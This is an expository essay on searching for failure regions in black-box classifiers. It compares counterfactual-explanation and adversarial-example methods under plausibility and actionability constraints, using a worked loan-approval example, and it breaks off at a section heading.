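# Using plausibility and actionability constraints to search for failure regions in black-box classifiers

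## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and failure regions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might name the object in a photograph, or approve or refuse a loan application. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from examples, and those rules are often too complex for anyone to understand. Two branches of machine-learning research work around this by changing an input and observing the effect on the decision. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, usually close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. It can show a refused loan applicant what would have led to an approval. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

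Researchers who work on counterfactual explanations now also require the changed input to look like real data (plausibility) and to respect what the person concerned can change and how (actionability). Both constraints were developed to meet the needs of people affected by decisions. A tester looking for a classifier's errors has different needs but may still benefit from the constraints, because errors on inputs that never arise are rarely worth fixing. However, the constraints may also exclude inputs that would reveal errors worth knowing about. The question is whether a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs learns more from a search under these constraints than from one that limits only the size of the change.

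### What a classifier returns and what a tester sees

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers or categories, and returns a label f(x). The entries in the list are the input's features, such as the pixel values of an image or the income, debts and age in a loan application. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a large neural network can be a black box even to its owner. Here, black-box access has a narrower meaning. The tester can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the model's weights or gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each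 feature.

Black-box classifiers differ in how much information they return with each prediction. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from commercial services of the time. Clarifai's detector of unsuitable images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for its top few classes only, and they did not sum to one. Google Photos returned labels with no scores. The number of inputs a tester may send, called the query budget, is also limited by price. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a search that needed a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

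In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) points out a mismatch between the methods in the two fields and the access their users have. People who explain a model usually have full access to it, and attackers can usually only query it, yet explanation methods in the literature tend to need only queries, while attack methods tend to assume full access. An outside tester who can only query a model can therefore use many existing explanation methods.

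### A lender's classifier

A small example will serve throughout. A lender's classifier computes the score

s = I − 10R, less 0.5 if the applicant is under 25,

and approves the loan when s is at least 2. I is monthly income and D is monthly debt payments, both in thousands of dollars. R is the ratio D/I, which the lender's system passes to the classifier as a separate feature. An applicant aged 30 earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it on debts. Her R is 0.30, her score is 4 − 3 = 1, and the lender refuses her.

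A tester with black-box access does not know the formula. If the output includes the score, one query shows that the applicant fell short by exactly 1, but an output of only "refused" does not show how far she was from approval. The table lists the refused applicant and three variations on her.

| Input | Age | I | D | R as entered | s | Decision | Possible applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
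| Original | 30 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.0 | Refuse | Yes |
| R lowered alone | 30 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | Approve | No |
| D lowered | 30 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.0 | Approve | Yes |
| D lowered, age 24 | 24 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.5 | Refuse | Yes |

Lowering R alone flips the decision, but no real applicant could match the resulting input, because a person with those debts and that income has a ratio of 0.30. Lowering the debt payments to $800, which also lowers R, flips the decision too, and such an applicant could exist. The classifier gives both inputs the same score because D affects the score only through R, so no number of queries could reveal which input is possible. The rule that R equals D/I has to come from outside the classifier.

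### Two problems with one form

The idea of explaining a classifier's decisions through counterfactuals took its present shape in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given an input x, the task is to find the changed input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. The 2017 method turns ordinary training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f stands for the model's numerical output and y′ is the output one wants. The multiplier λ grows until the output comes close enough to y′. Despite the title, the experiments used an optimiser that needs gradients. The black box stays shut only for the person who reads the explanation.

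The choice of distance can change which counterfactual the search returns, even for the same classifier and applicant. The 2017 paper suggests dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data, and adding up the results. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies more. Suppose the deviation is 1.5 for income (I) and 0.1 for the debt ratio (R). Raising I from 4 to 5 with R left at 0.30 gives a distance of 0.67, and lowering R from 0.30 to 0.20 gives a distance of 1, so the search returns the increase in income. If the deviation of R were 0.2, lowering R would give a distance of 0.5, and the search would return that change instead.

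The adversarial problem is older. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change and m is the number of pixels. The last condition only keeps each pixel within the range of brightness that an image can have. If we write x′ for x + r, then ‖r‖ is a distance between x and x′, and with two classes, requiring the label l is the same as requiring a different label. Apart from the pixel condition, this is the counterfactual problem. The 2017 paper made this connection, describing an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial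 Examples*, later identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. On handwritten digits, one network still classified 51 per cent of images correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. An optimised search can therefore find errors that random sampling would almost never find. The effect persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

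Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in purpose. An explanation should make the change visible, so it favours a few changes to meaningful features, whereas an attack should hide the change, so it typically spreads it thinly over many pixels. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved with €5,000 more in salary and one loan fewer. She can also discover that claiming two more pets than she owns would get her approved. Both changes flip the decision, but claiming extra pets alters only the form and not her circumstances.

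Freiesleben argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples also differ by definition. If a digit classifier is never wrong, the nearest image to a given 3 that it classifies as something else really is, say, a 9. The perfect classifier therefore has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples. An adversarial example must be misclassified, so the input must have a correct label. The argument is sound, and it matters to a tester because solving the shared problem yields only a changed decision. The tester needs a separate way to tell whether that change is an error.

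Freiesleben argues that counterfactual searches on images return errors so reliably because training images fill a minute part of the space of all possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart within it. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably in a region where the network has seen no data and its answer is little better than a guess. Tables of people's attributes have fewer features and simpler links between them, so the nearest input that flips the label is more often a sensible one. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, met the image version of the problem in a system that estimates travel costs from a map and then plans the shortest route. When they searched for the nearest map that would change the route, they got an adversarial example that looked the same as the original, with faint noise added.

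### Adding the two constraints

The remedy in the explanation literature is to add conditions on x′. In the notation of Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, slightly simplified, the problem becomes

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), x′ ∈ P and x′ ∈ A(x).

P is the set of plausible inputs, those that fit the distribution of real data, and it is the same for everybody. A(x) is the set of inputs that the person described by x could reach, so it varies from person to person. An unconstrained perturbation is limited only in size. According to Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, adversarial methods seldom took plausibility or actionability into account, although Freiesleben cites some attacks on tabular data that restrict changes to keep a fraud believable.

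The sets of plausible and actionable counterfactuals overlap but are not identical. Karimi and colleagues describe a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students with the same record and a different birthplace do get visas, so changing his birthplace gives a plausible counterfactual, but not one he can act on. A person can also take a series of possible steps and end up with a combination of features so rare that the classifier had little relevant training data. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) counts a counterfactual as feasible if it obeys the actionability and causal constraints for that person, and treats plausibility as an additional property.

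Neither set is easy to define. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of plausibility. Guidotti's definition requires that feature values stay within the range seen in the data and that the whole input not be an outlier. The lender example shows why the second requirement is needed. An income of 4, debt payments of 1.2 and a ratio of 0.20 would each pass if checked separately, but they cannot occur together because 1.2 divided by 4 is 0.30. The combination breaks a validity constraint, which is a rule that every real input obeys.

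For actionability, Karimi and colleagues define the allowed set through actions. A person changes some features, those changes affect others, and x′ is the result. Our applicant can pay down debt, and when D falls to 0.8, R automatically falls to 0.20. She could also earn more. If the search holds R at 0.30, the income she needs comes out as 5. If R is instead computed from D and I, it falls as her income rises, and the threshold is about 4.61. Here the constraint corrects the size of the change she needs, as well as ruling out impossible answers.

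These rules are meant to help the applicant, so a tester may want to relax some of them. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's age is useless as advice, but Guidotti notes that changes to features nobody can act on may help reveal bias in the system.

### Why a region tells a tester more than a point

Software testers have long known that a program that fails on one input will most likely fail on neighbouring inputs. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports this from several independent earlier studies and defines a failure region as a group of test inputs that cluster together and cause the software to fail. For a classifier, a failure region is a connected set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong or violates a stated requirement. Including violated requirements matches practice in safety engineering, where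 Corso and colleagues count any violation of the specification as a failure. It also allows testing when nobody knows the right answer for each input.

Suppose that the lender has a written policy that age must play no part in its decisions. The 24-year-old in the last row of the table then exposes a failure, because a 25-year-old with identical finances gets the loan. On its own this case says little. It might be a quirk of one set of numbers. But the failure region contains every applicant under 25 for whom

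2 ≤ I − 10D/I < 2.5.

At an income of $4,000, that means monthly debt payments above $600 and up to $800; at $6,000, above $2,100 and up to $2,400. The region is a band across the chart of income against debt. Its edges are exactly 0.5 apart in score and it ends abruptly at age 25, which is nearly enough to identify the faulty term in the formula. The lender can count how many past applicants fell inside the band. After a repair, a tester can send new inputs from it to see whether the failure is gone or has moved.

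Huang and colleagues also distinguish, in general terms, between the size of a failure region and its shape and location. The size gives the failure rate, which is the share of all possible inputs that fail, while the shape and location can help developers find the fault and repair the program. An approximate description of the region can still be useful. In their example, the true region is a circle, and four failing points on its edge define a square that two pairs of inequalities describe completely. The square covers 64 per cent of the circle, and a regular hexagon through six points would cover 83 per cent. Failures may also be scattered points, which no such description captures, but *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) cites several studies that found blocks and strips more often.

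That evidence comes from conventional programs, and neural networks might have behaved differently. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling. But these pockets have some volume. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) criticises existing attacks for producing only a single point, and grows regions around such points that provably contain only adversarial examples, often more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different values, so a region of 10¹⁰⁰ images may contain none that a camera will ever record. A region's importance depends on its probability under the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use.

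Much of the latest work on grouping errors starts from collected data instead of searching for new inputs. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for "error slices" in medical imaging data. An error slice is a coherent subset of the data, such as scans from one view or patients from one demographic group, on which a black-box classifier consistently underperforms. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for compact slices in which all the errors share a cause, because these support a targeted fix. Every member of a slice is a real input with a known label, which is an advantage. Unlike a search that generates new inputs, however, slices cannot show failures on inputs nobody has yet collected.

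### Four measures of an informative search

Whether an attack succeeded is a natural measure for attackers but a poor one for testers. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) observes that adversarial attacks optimise the strength of a misclassification within a size limit and ignore the diversity and coverage of the failures. To judge which of two searches is more informative, we need to compare the share of their finds that are true errors, how often such inputs occur in use, how much the finds help to repair the model, and how many queries each search used.

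If a search reported both flips found for the 30-year-old applicant as failures, its share of true errors would be zero. Lowering the debt payment produces an approval that any sensible lender would give. Lowering the ratio produces an input with no right answer, so the classifier's answer can't be wrong.

Unconstrained search looks weakest when judged by how often the inputs it finds occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore how inputs arise in operation will probably waste their budget on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) makes a related point about ordinary accuracy figures, which estimate reliability only if the test set represents the inputs the classifier will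 meet. However, whether an input is realistic depends on who controls it. If the lender computes R itself, no application will ever arrive with R at 0.20 and D/I at 0.30. If applicants enter R themselves, one may arrive as soon as somebody learns that it helps their application.

Repair is harder to score. The cleanest way is to fix or retrain the model using the failures found, then measure its error rate on fresh inputs from the operational distribution. Failures found without constraints can do well on this measure. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier and brought its test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using a standard technique for preventing overfitting and about 1.3 per cent when they added a second one. But the gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the network's inner layers,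 which a tester with black-box access cannot reach.

Comparing searches by query count alone can be unfair, because a constrained search may also use training data or an expert's time before it sends its first input. In a hypothetical comparison, two searches each use 10,000 queries. The unconstrained search returns 400 flips, of which 20 are true errors, and the constrained search returns 50 flips, of which 30 are true errors. The constrained search has a higher share of true errors (60 per cent against 5) and needs fewer queries per error (about 333 against 500). But if its 30 errors all lie in the under-25 age band, while the unconstrained search's 20 come from a dozen unrelated faults that real applicants also trigger, the lender would learn more about what to repair from the unconstrained search.

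## Keeping the search within the data distribution

Nobody knows the true distribution of loan applicants or photographs, so a tester cannot compute the set P of plausible inputs exactly. Every method uses a sample of real examples to compute a score that estimates how plausible a candidate input is. The tester either rejects candidates with a poor score or builds the score into the search. The scores differ in the data they need and in the kinds of unrealistic inputs they fail to exclude.

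The tester must also decide which distribution the input should fit. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define a plausible counterfactual as one drawn from the true distribution of the target class, the class the search wants the classifier to assign. That suits a refused loan applicant, who needs to resemble people who repay their loans. A tester who uses this definition will find few errors, because the lender should approve applicants who look like typical good borrowers. The tester should instead search for inputs that are plausible among all applicants, or among applicants of the original class.

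### Distance to real examples

The simplest score is the distance from a candidate to the nearest real example. Guidotti uses the nearest example in the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues average the distance over a sample of that class, so that one outlier cannot give an implausible candidate a good score. *CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for tabular data that uses the k nearest examples of any class. It measures Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts a changed category as 1, and averages over all features. These scores require a table of real inputs but no queries to the classifier.

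An unrealistic input can be close to a recorded example. Dandl and colleagues show that a candidate in an empty gap between two dense clusters can be close to an example at the edge of one of them. In the lender's data, the score can even rank an impossible input as more plausible than a possible one. Suppose that debt payments (D) vary over a range of 5 and the debt ratio (R) over a range of 1, and that the nearest recorded applicant is our original 30-year-old. Lowering R alone to 0.20, which is impossible, gives a Gower distance of (0.1/1)/4 = 0.025. Lowering D to 0.8, which also lowers R, is possible but gives a larger distance of (0.4/5 + 0.1/1)/4 = 0.045 because it changes more features.

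Some methods avoid this by returning only real examples. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) describes one that links neighbouring training examples in a graph and follows the shortest path to an example with the desired label. But these methods have few examples to choose from where data are sparse, and they limit a tester to data that have already been collected.

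### A density threshold

Artelt and Hammer themselves use density, which measures how much of the data lies around a point relative to the volume it occupies. They require the density at x′ to be at least some threshold δ. One way to estimate density is to place a small bump on every training example and add up the bumps, but the resulting constraint is hard to optimise. They therefore fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as m bell-shaped clusters:

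p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ).

Here πⱼ is the share of the data in cluster j, μⱼ is the cluster's centre and the matrix Σⱼ describes its spread. The simplified test replaces the sum with its largest term. This term never exceeds the sum, so any input that passes the simplified test also passes the original one. It is never less than 1/m of the sum, which limits how many good inputs the simplification can reject.

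For a single cluster, taking logarithms of πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ) ≥ δ and multiplying by −2 gives

(x − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x − μⱼ) + cⱼ ≤ −2 log δ, where cⱼ = −2 log πⱼ + d log 2π + log det Σⱼ

and d is the number of features. The first term is the squared distance from the centre, measured in units of the cluster's own spread, so the constraint confines x′ to an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is convex: a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. If the other parts of the problem are convex too, an optimiser can find the nearest acceptable point quickly and reliably. The method solves one such problem for each cluster and keeps the answer closest to x.

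Artelt and Hammer tested this constraint on five datasets with two simple classifiers, setting δ to the median density of the training examples in the target class. The constraint raised the density of the counterfactuals in every case but also moved them further from the original. On the wine data with a linear classifier, the median log-density rose from −82 to −38, while the median distance rose from 5 to 50. On house prices, the log-density hardly improved (from −39.5 to −38.1), yet the distance nearly doubled. Computing time also rose, for example from 30 to 70 milliseconds per input.

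The fast solution requires access to the classifier's weights or thresholds. The condition on the label must also be convex, which holds for linear models and for the separate branches of a decision tree. With black-box access, a tester can still use the ellipsoids to filter candidates or choose where to sample. Density estimates become unreliable as the number of features grows. Artelt and Hammer compressed their digit images to 40 numbers before estimating density, and left high-dimensional data to later work.

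They also prove that if a classifier never errs, the input nearest to x with density at least δ in the target class already has the target label, so removing the classifier from the problem leaves the answer unchanged. A weaker version requires the classifier to be right only at x and at the nearest sufficiently dense point of each other class. The digit experiments fit this result. Without the density constraint, the two classifiers gave different counterfactuals, most of which looked like adversarial examples. Adding the constraint made them give almost identical images that looked like the requested digit. Measuring density in the target class therefore has a practical drawback for testing, because an answer that is the same for two quite different classifiers reveals very little about either of them.

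### Autoencoders and generative models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. After training on real data, it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between x′ and its rebuilt version can serve as a plausibility score. A 2019 method that Artelt and Hammer discuss adds this reconstruction error to the search objective. It also adds the distance between the code of x′ and the average code of the target class, which speeds up the search but pulls it towards correctly classified inputs. Artelt and Hammer object that nothing guarantees a plausible result, or even a changed label, without extensive tuning, and that a good autoencoder is hard to train on little data. A low error also shows only that the network can rebuild the input, and a network with a long code may rebuild many inputs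 that never occur.

A generative model allows a stricter approach in which every candidate is an output of the generator. The search changes the code instead of the input:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(G(E(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x).

The encoder E turns x into a code, the generator G turns codes into inputs, and δ is now the change in the code. One such method, C-CHVAE, described by Pawelczyk and colleagues, solves the problem by drawing random codes near E(x), generating the corresponding inputs, querying the classifier with them, and widening the radius until the label changes. This works with black-box access but requires enough data to train the generator first. Because G(E(x)) is rarely identical to x, a tester should query the classifier with G(E(x)) before changing the code. Otherwise the tester may mistake a label change caused by blurring for a failure found by the search.

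A search can only find plausible inputs if its generator can produce them. In *ECCCos from the Black Box*, an early draft of the 2023 paper, Altmeyer searched the codes of a poorly fitted generator for a way to turn an 8 into a 3. The search was bound to fail because the generator could not produce plausible digits. Other faults are less obvious. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining models of time series, checks its generator directly. If the generator's predictions are well calibrated, 10 per cent of new observations should fall below its predicted 10 per cent mark, 20 per cent below the 20 per cent mark, and so on. The largest gap between the observed and expected shares, which is 0 for perfect calibration, ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. This poor calibration appeared on the same kinds of data for which the explanations scored best, so a successful search is weak evidence that the generator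 is sound.

### Random forests for tables

Dandl and colleagues argue that neural generators suit images and text better than tables, which mix numbers with categories. They use an adversarial random forest instead. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in the space of inputs. Training starts with fake rows whose features are sampled independently of each other. A forest learns to tell these from real rows. The method then makes better fakes by sampling each feature separately from the real rows within one leaf, trains a new forest against them, and repeats until the forest can no longer tell real from fake. At that point the features are roughly independent inside each leaf, and the density is

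p̂(x) = Σₗ πₗ Πⱼ p̂ₗⱼ(xⱼ).

The sum runs over the leaves that contain x, πₗ is the leaf's share of the real data (normalised over all trees), and p̂ₗⱼ is the density of feature j within leaf l.

To test the estimate, Dandl and colleagues generated artificial datasets with 2 to 20 features and known densities. The forest's plausibility score had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density, against 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real example. Generating counterfactuals directly from the forest was also the fastest method they compared. In a coffee quality dataset, one counterfactual changed a batch's country of origin from Taiwan to Colombia and its variety from Typica to Caturra, the most common variety in the Colombian data.

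The method requires classifier queries before the search begins, because the forest includes the classifier's prediction as an extra column so that it can generate rows with the desired decision. In the experiments this column had 5,000 entries. A black-box tester would need one query for each, but the same forest can be reused for every starting input. The rows it generates also satisfy exact rules only approximately. If one leaf covers incomes from 3.8 to 4.2 and debt payments from 0.7 to 1.3, sampling its features separately can still combine debt payments of 1.2 with a ratio of 0.20. More data would shrink the leaves and the violations, but the rule that R equals D/I has to be enforced separately.

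### Connection to correctly classified data

The scores so far measure how well an input fits the data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) also consider the classifier's decisions. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the classifier's label stays the same along that path. Otherwise, the counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket, where its label may be an artefact of training.

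The test can't query every point on a path, so it uses a chain of points, each within a small distance ε of the next. Starting from x, it finds a₀, the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label, and samples many points from the ball around x whose radius is the distance to a₀. It queries the classifier on every sampled point, keeps those with the same label as a₀, and groups points that are connected by chains. Any group that includes a₀ is justified. For each remaining group, the test samples further out, layer by layer, until the group connects to another correctly classified example or stops growing. The tester needs the training data and many queries, but no access to the classifier's internals.

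Laugel and colleagues applied the test to four datasets with few features. Between 29 and 81 per cent of the inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81 per cent came from a random forest predicting whether offenders would reoffend, where on average 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On house prices, that average was 16 per cent for a random forest and 6 per cent for a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries.

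Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the dataset and method, 63 to 100 per cent of the results were justified, with 94 to 98 per cent on the reoffending data. They treat the unjustified results as a failure of the methods, but a tester might want to find more of them. The classifier's label in these pockets has no connection to any correct example, which makes the pockets good candidates for failure regions, and the existing methods mostly missed them. However, some pockets may contain no input that would ever occur, because the test samples uniformly, and the label in a pocket can still be right.

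Justification does not prove that a label is correct either. Logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary, has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, yet it makes plenty of errors. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments which suggested that adversarial examples are also justified. The path does not need to pass through realistic inputs either. In the lender example, the impossible input has debts of 1.2 and a ratio of 0.20. Gradually lowering the debts to 0.8, with everything else fixed, leads to a genuine applicant, and the score stays at 2 and the decision stays "approve" throughout. If the lender's data include that applicant as a good borrower, the impossible input is justified.

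### Plausible counterfactuals and plausible adversarial examples

If plausibility separated explanations from attacks, counterfactual methods would return different inputs from adversarial methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this mathematically and empirically. They first compared the 2017 counterfactual method with two well-known attacks that don't check plausibility, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool.

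Take a linear score f(x) = wᵀx + b with the decision boundary at zero, and let m be the increase in score that the search needs. With squared distance as the penalty, the counterfactual method moves x by

λm w / (1 + λ‖w‖²),

which approaches m w/‖w‖² as the multiplier λ grows. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves x by c·w, where c is a constant that the attacker sets, and DeepFool moves it by −f(x) w/‖w‖². If c equals m/‖w‖² and the target score is zero, all three end at the same point. (The paper states this for one finite value of the multiplier, which rests on a slip in the algebra, but the result holds in the limit.) For other settings, the theorems bound the distance between the outputs. The bounds tighten as x approaches the decision boundary and loosen as the gradient w gets longer.

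In the lender example, the score depends on income and the ratio with weights 1 and −10, and the applicant needs one more point. All three methods would raise her income by about $10 a month and lower her ratio from 0.30 to about 0.20 while leaving her debts at $1,200, so the explanation and the attack produce the same impossible applicant.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactual explanations, with a method for finding "natural adversarial examples". Both search a generative model. If they use the same encoder and generator and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, the two methods solve the same problem. Their outputs can still differ because each method samples codes at random. The distance between the outputs is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeeded and L limits how much the generator's output can change per unit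 of change in the code.

The experiments used data on income, bail decisions and credit. All the bounds held, although for neural networks they relied on local linear approximations. For each input, the researchers ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. The table gives the average correlations for neural network classifiers on two of the datasets.

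| Counterfactual method | Adversarial method | Bail data | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2017 method | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2017 method | Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | Natural adversarial examples | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The methods' results depend mostly on whether they use a generator and little on their purpose. The near-perfect agreement in the last row is partly due to the experimental setup, in which both methods used the same generator, whereas the original adversarial method used a different kind. Even so, the results undermine the claim that plausibility separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because either can be plausible or implausible. The experiments did not check whether the new labels were wrong,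 which would have required a separate error test and, in some cases, human judges.

Recent benchmarks do not always measure plausibility. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared a new counterfactual search with nine earlier heuristic methods, including several attacks, on 9,000 cases from four tabular datasets. It scored validity, distance and running time, and checked that each result obeyed limits on which features could change and how. DeepFool and another attack mostly returned points that flipped the decision but broke those limits. An adversarial search based on projected gradient descent returned valid counterfactuals in 93.6 per cent of cases. An adversarial search can therefore satisfy explicit constraints, but these scores do not measure whether its results resemble real people.

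### When plausibility comes from the generator

Altmeyer and colleagues also object that when a separate generator is used to make counterfactuals plausible, a realistic result may reflect what the generator has learned about the data and reveal little about the classifier. In their example, three methods each altered the same image of a 9 until a digit classifier with over 90 per cent accuracy labelled it a 7 with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one, made with a generator, looked much more like a 7. Because the classifier labelled all three as 7s, agreement with its output is not enough to determine which image best explains its behaviour.

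Later work on images has found related problems. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an encoder trained separately from the classifier can introduce its own bias. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier called it a bulbul. The edited image is realistic, but it is almost impossible to tell why the label changed. The paper therefore confines the changes to one region of the image.

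Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a counterfactual should first be faithful, meaning consistent with what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. To measure this, they turn the classifier into a crude generator. They define the energy E(x) of an input as minus the classifier's raw score for the target class, so a high score means low energy. Starting from a random input, they repeatedly apply

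x ← x − (ε²/2)∇E(x) + εr,

where ∇E is the gradient of the energy, r is random noise and ε sets the size of the step. The results approximate what the classifier treats as typical of the class. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class.

Their search method, ECCCo, uses the same idea without generating any samples. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms: the loss for not reaching the target label, the distance from the original, the energy of x′, and a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a set of labels that could reasonably apply to each input. The search avoids inputs with several such labels because their classification is uncertain. The counterfactual can then be only as plausible as what the classifier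 has learned about the class.

Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo matched the state of the art without a separate generator, and that its counterfactuals were plausible only when the classifier had learned a plausible representation of the data. Ensembles of networks did well, as did classifiers trained to model the inputs along with the labels. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) used faithful counterfactuals during training, which reduced implausibility by up to 90 per cent and made the classifiers more robust to adversarial examples.

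ECCCo needs gradients, so a tester with black-box access cannot run it directly. But the objection to generators is less serious for testing than for explanation, because a generator affects which inputs the tester sends, not how the classifier labels them. If the classifier mislabels a realistic input, the error is real even though a generator produced the input.

A search restricted to plausible inputs can miss errors on other inputs. According to the 2026 training paper, a classifier can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, warns that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust "fundamentally untrustworthy systems". If a search finds no failures, that result applies only to the inputs its generator can produce. A tester should report this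 limit with the result, especially if attackers could submit other inputs.

### What a cut-off does to small groups

A plausibility constraint excludes some inputs that describe real people. Suppose that the lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 belong to a small group, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. A tester discards the 1,000 applicants in the least dense 1 per cent as implausible. If all of them belong to the small group, the cut-off has removed half of that group. In general, a cut-off that removes a share q of the population can remove up to q/g of a group that makes up a share g of the population.

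An ordinary density estimate can come close to this worst case. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian mixture with two features, in which each group is one cluster, far from the other. If the clusters have the same spread, the small group's density is 49 times lower at matching points because it has 49 times fewer members. A cut-off that removes 1 per cent of all applicants then removes 500 people from each group, which is 25 per cent of the small group and 0.5 per cent of the large one. If the small group is also more varied, with variances k times as large, the same cut-off removes a share k/(2(1 + k)) of it, which is 37.5 per cent for k = 3 and approaches half as k grows. With the median cut-off that Artelt and Hammer used, applied here to all applicants, the entire small group would count as implausible.

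The loss can hide most of a small group's errors but only a small share of all errors. In the worst case above, suppose the classifier is wrong about 30 per cent of the 1,000 people removed and 5 per cent of everybody else. The search can no longer reach 300 of the 5,250 errors, which is about 6 per cent of the total but 86 per cent of the small group's 350 errors. A tester who looked only at the group's remaining members would estimate its error rate at 5 per cent, when it is 17.5 per cent.

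Other scores carry a similar risk, since members of a small group tend to have more distant neighbours and contribute less to training a generator. If the data record who belongs to the group, the tester can estimate density within each group and apply the 1 per cent cut-off separately, which would remove only 20 of the 2,000. This requires enough examples to estimate the smaller group's density, and it cannot protect groups that the data do not identify. A simpler precaution is to score a set of real applicants before the search and count how many the constraint rejects in each known group. This uses none of the query budget if the score depends only on the data.

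## Rules about which features can change

A plausibility score can accept a loan applicant whose debt ratio (R) does not match her debt payments (D) and income (I), so a tester has to write down rules such as R = D/I and enforce them separately. But studies of counterfactual explanations and of attacks on classifiers often list different kinds of rules together, and a tester who enforces all of them will exclude some of the inputs most worth testing.

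### Three kinds of rule

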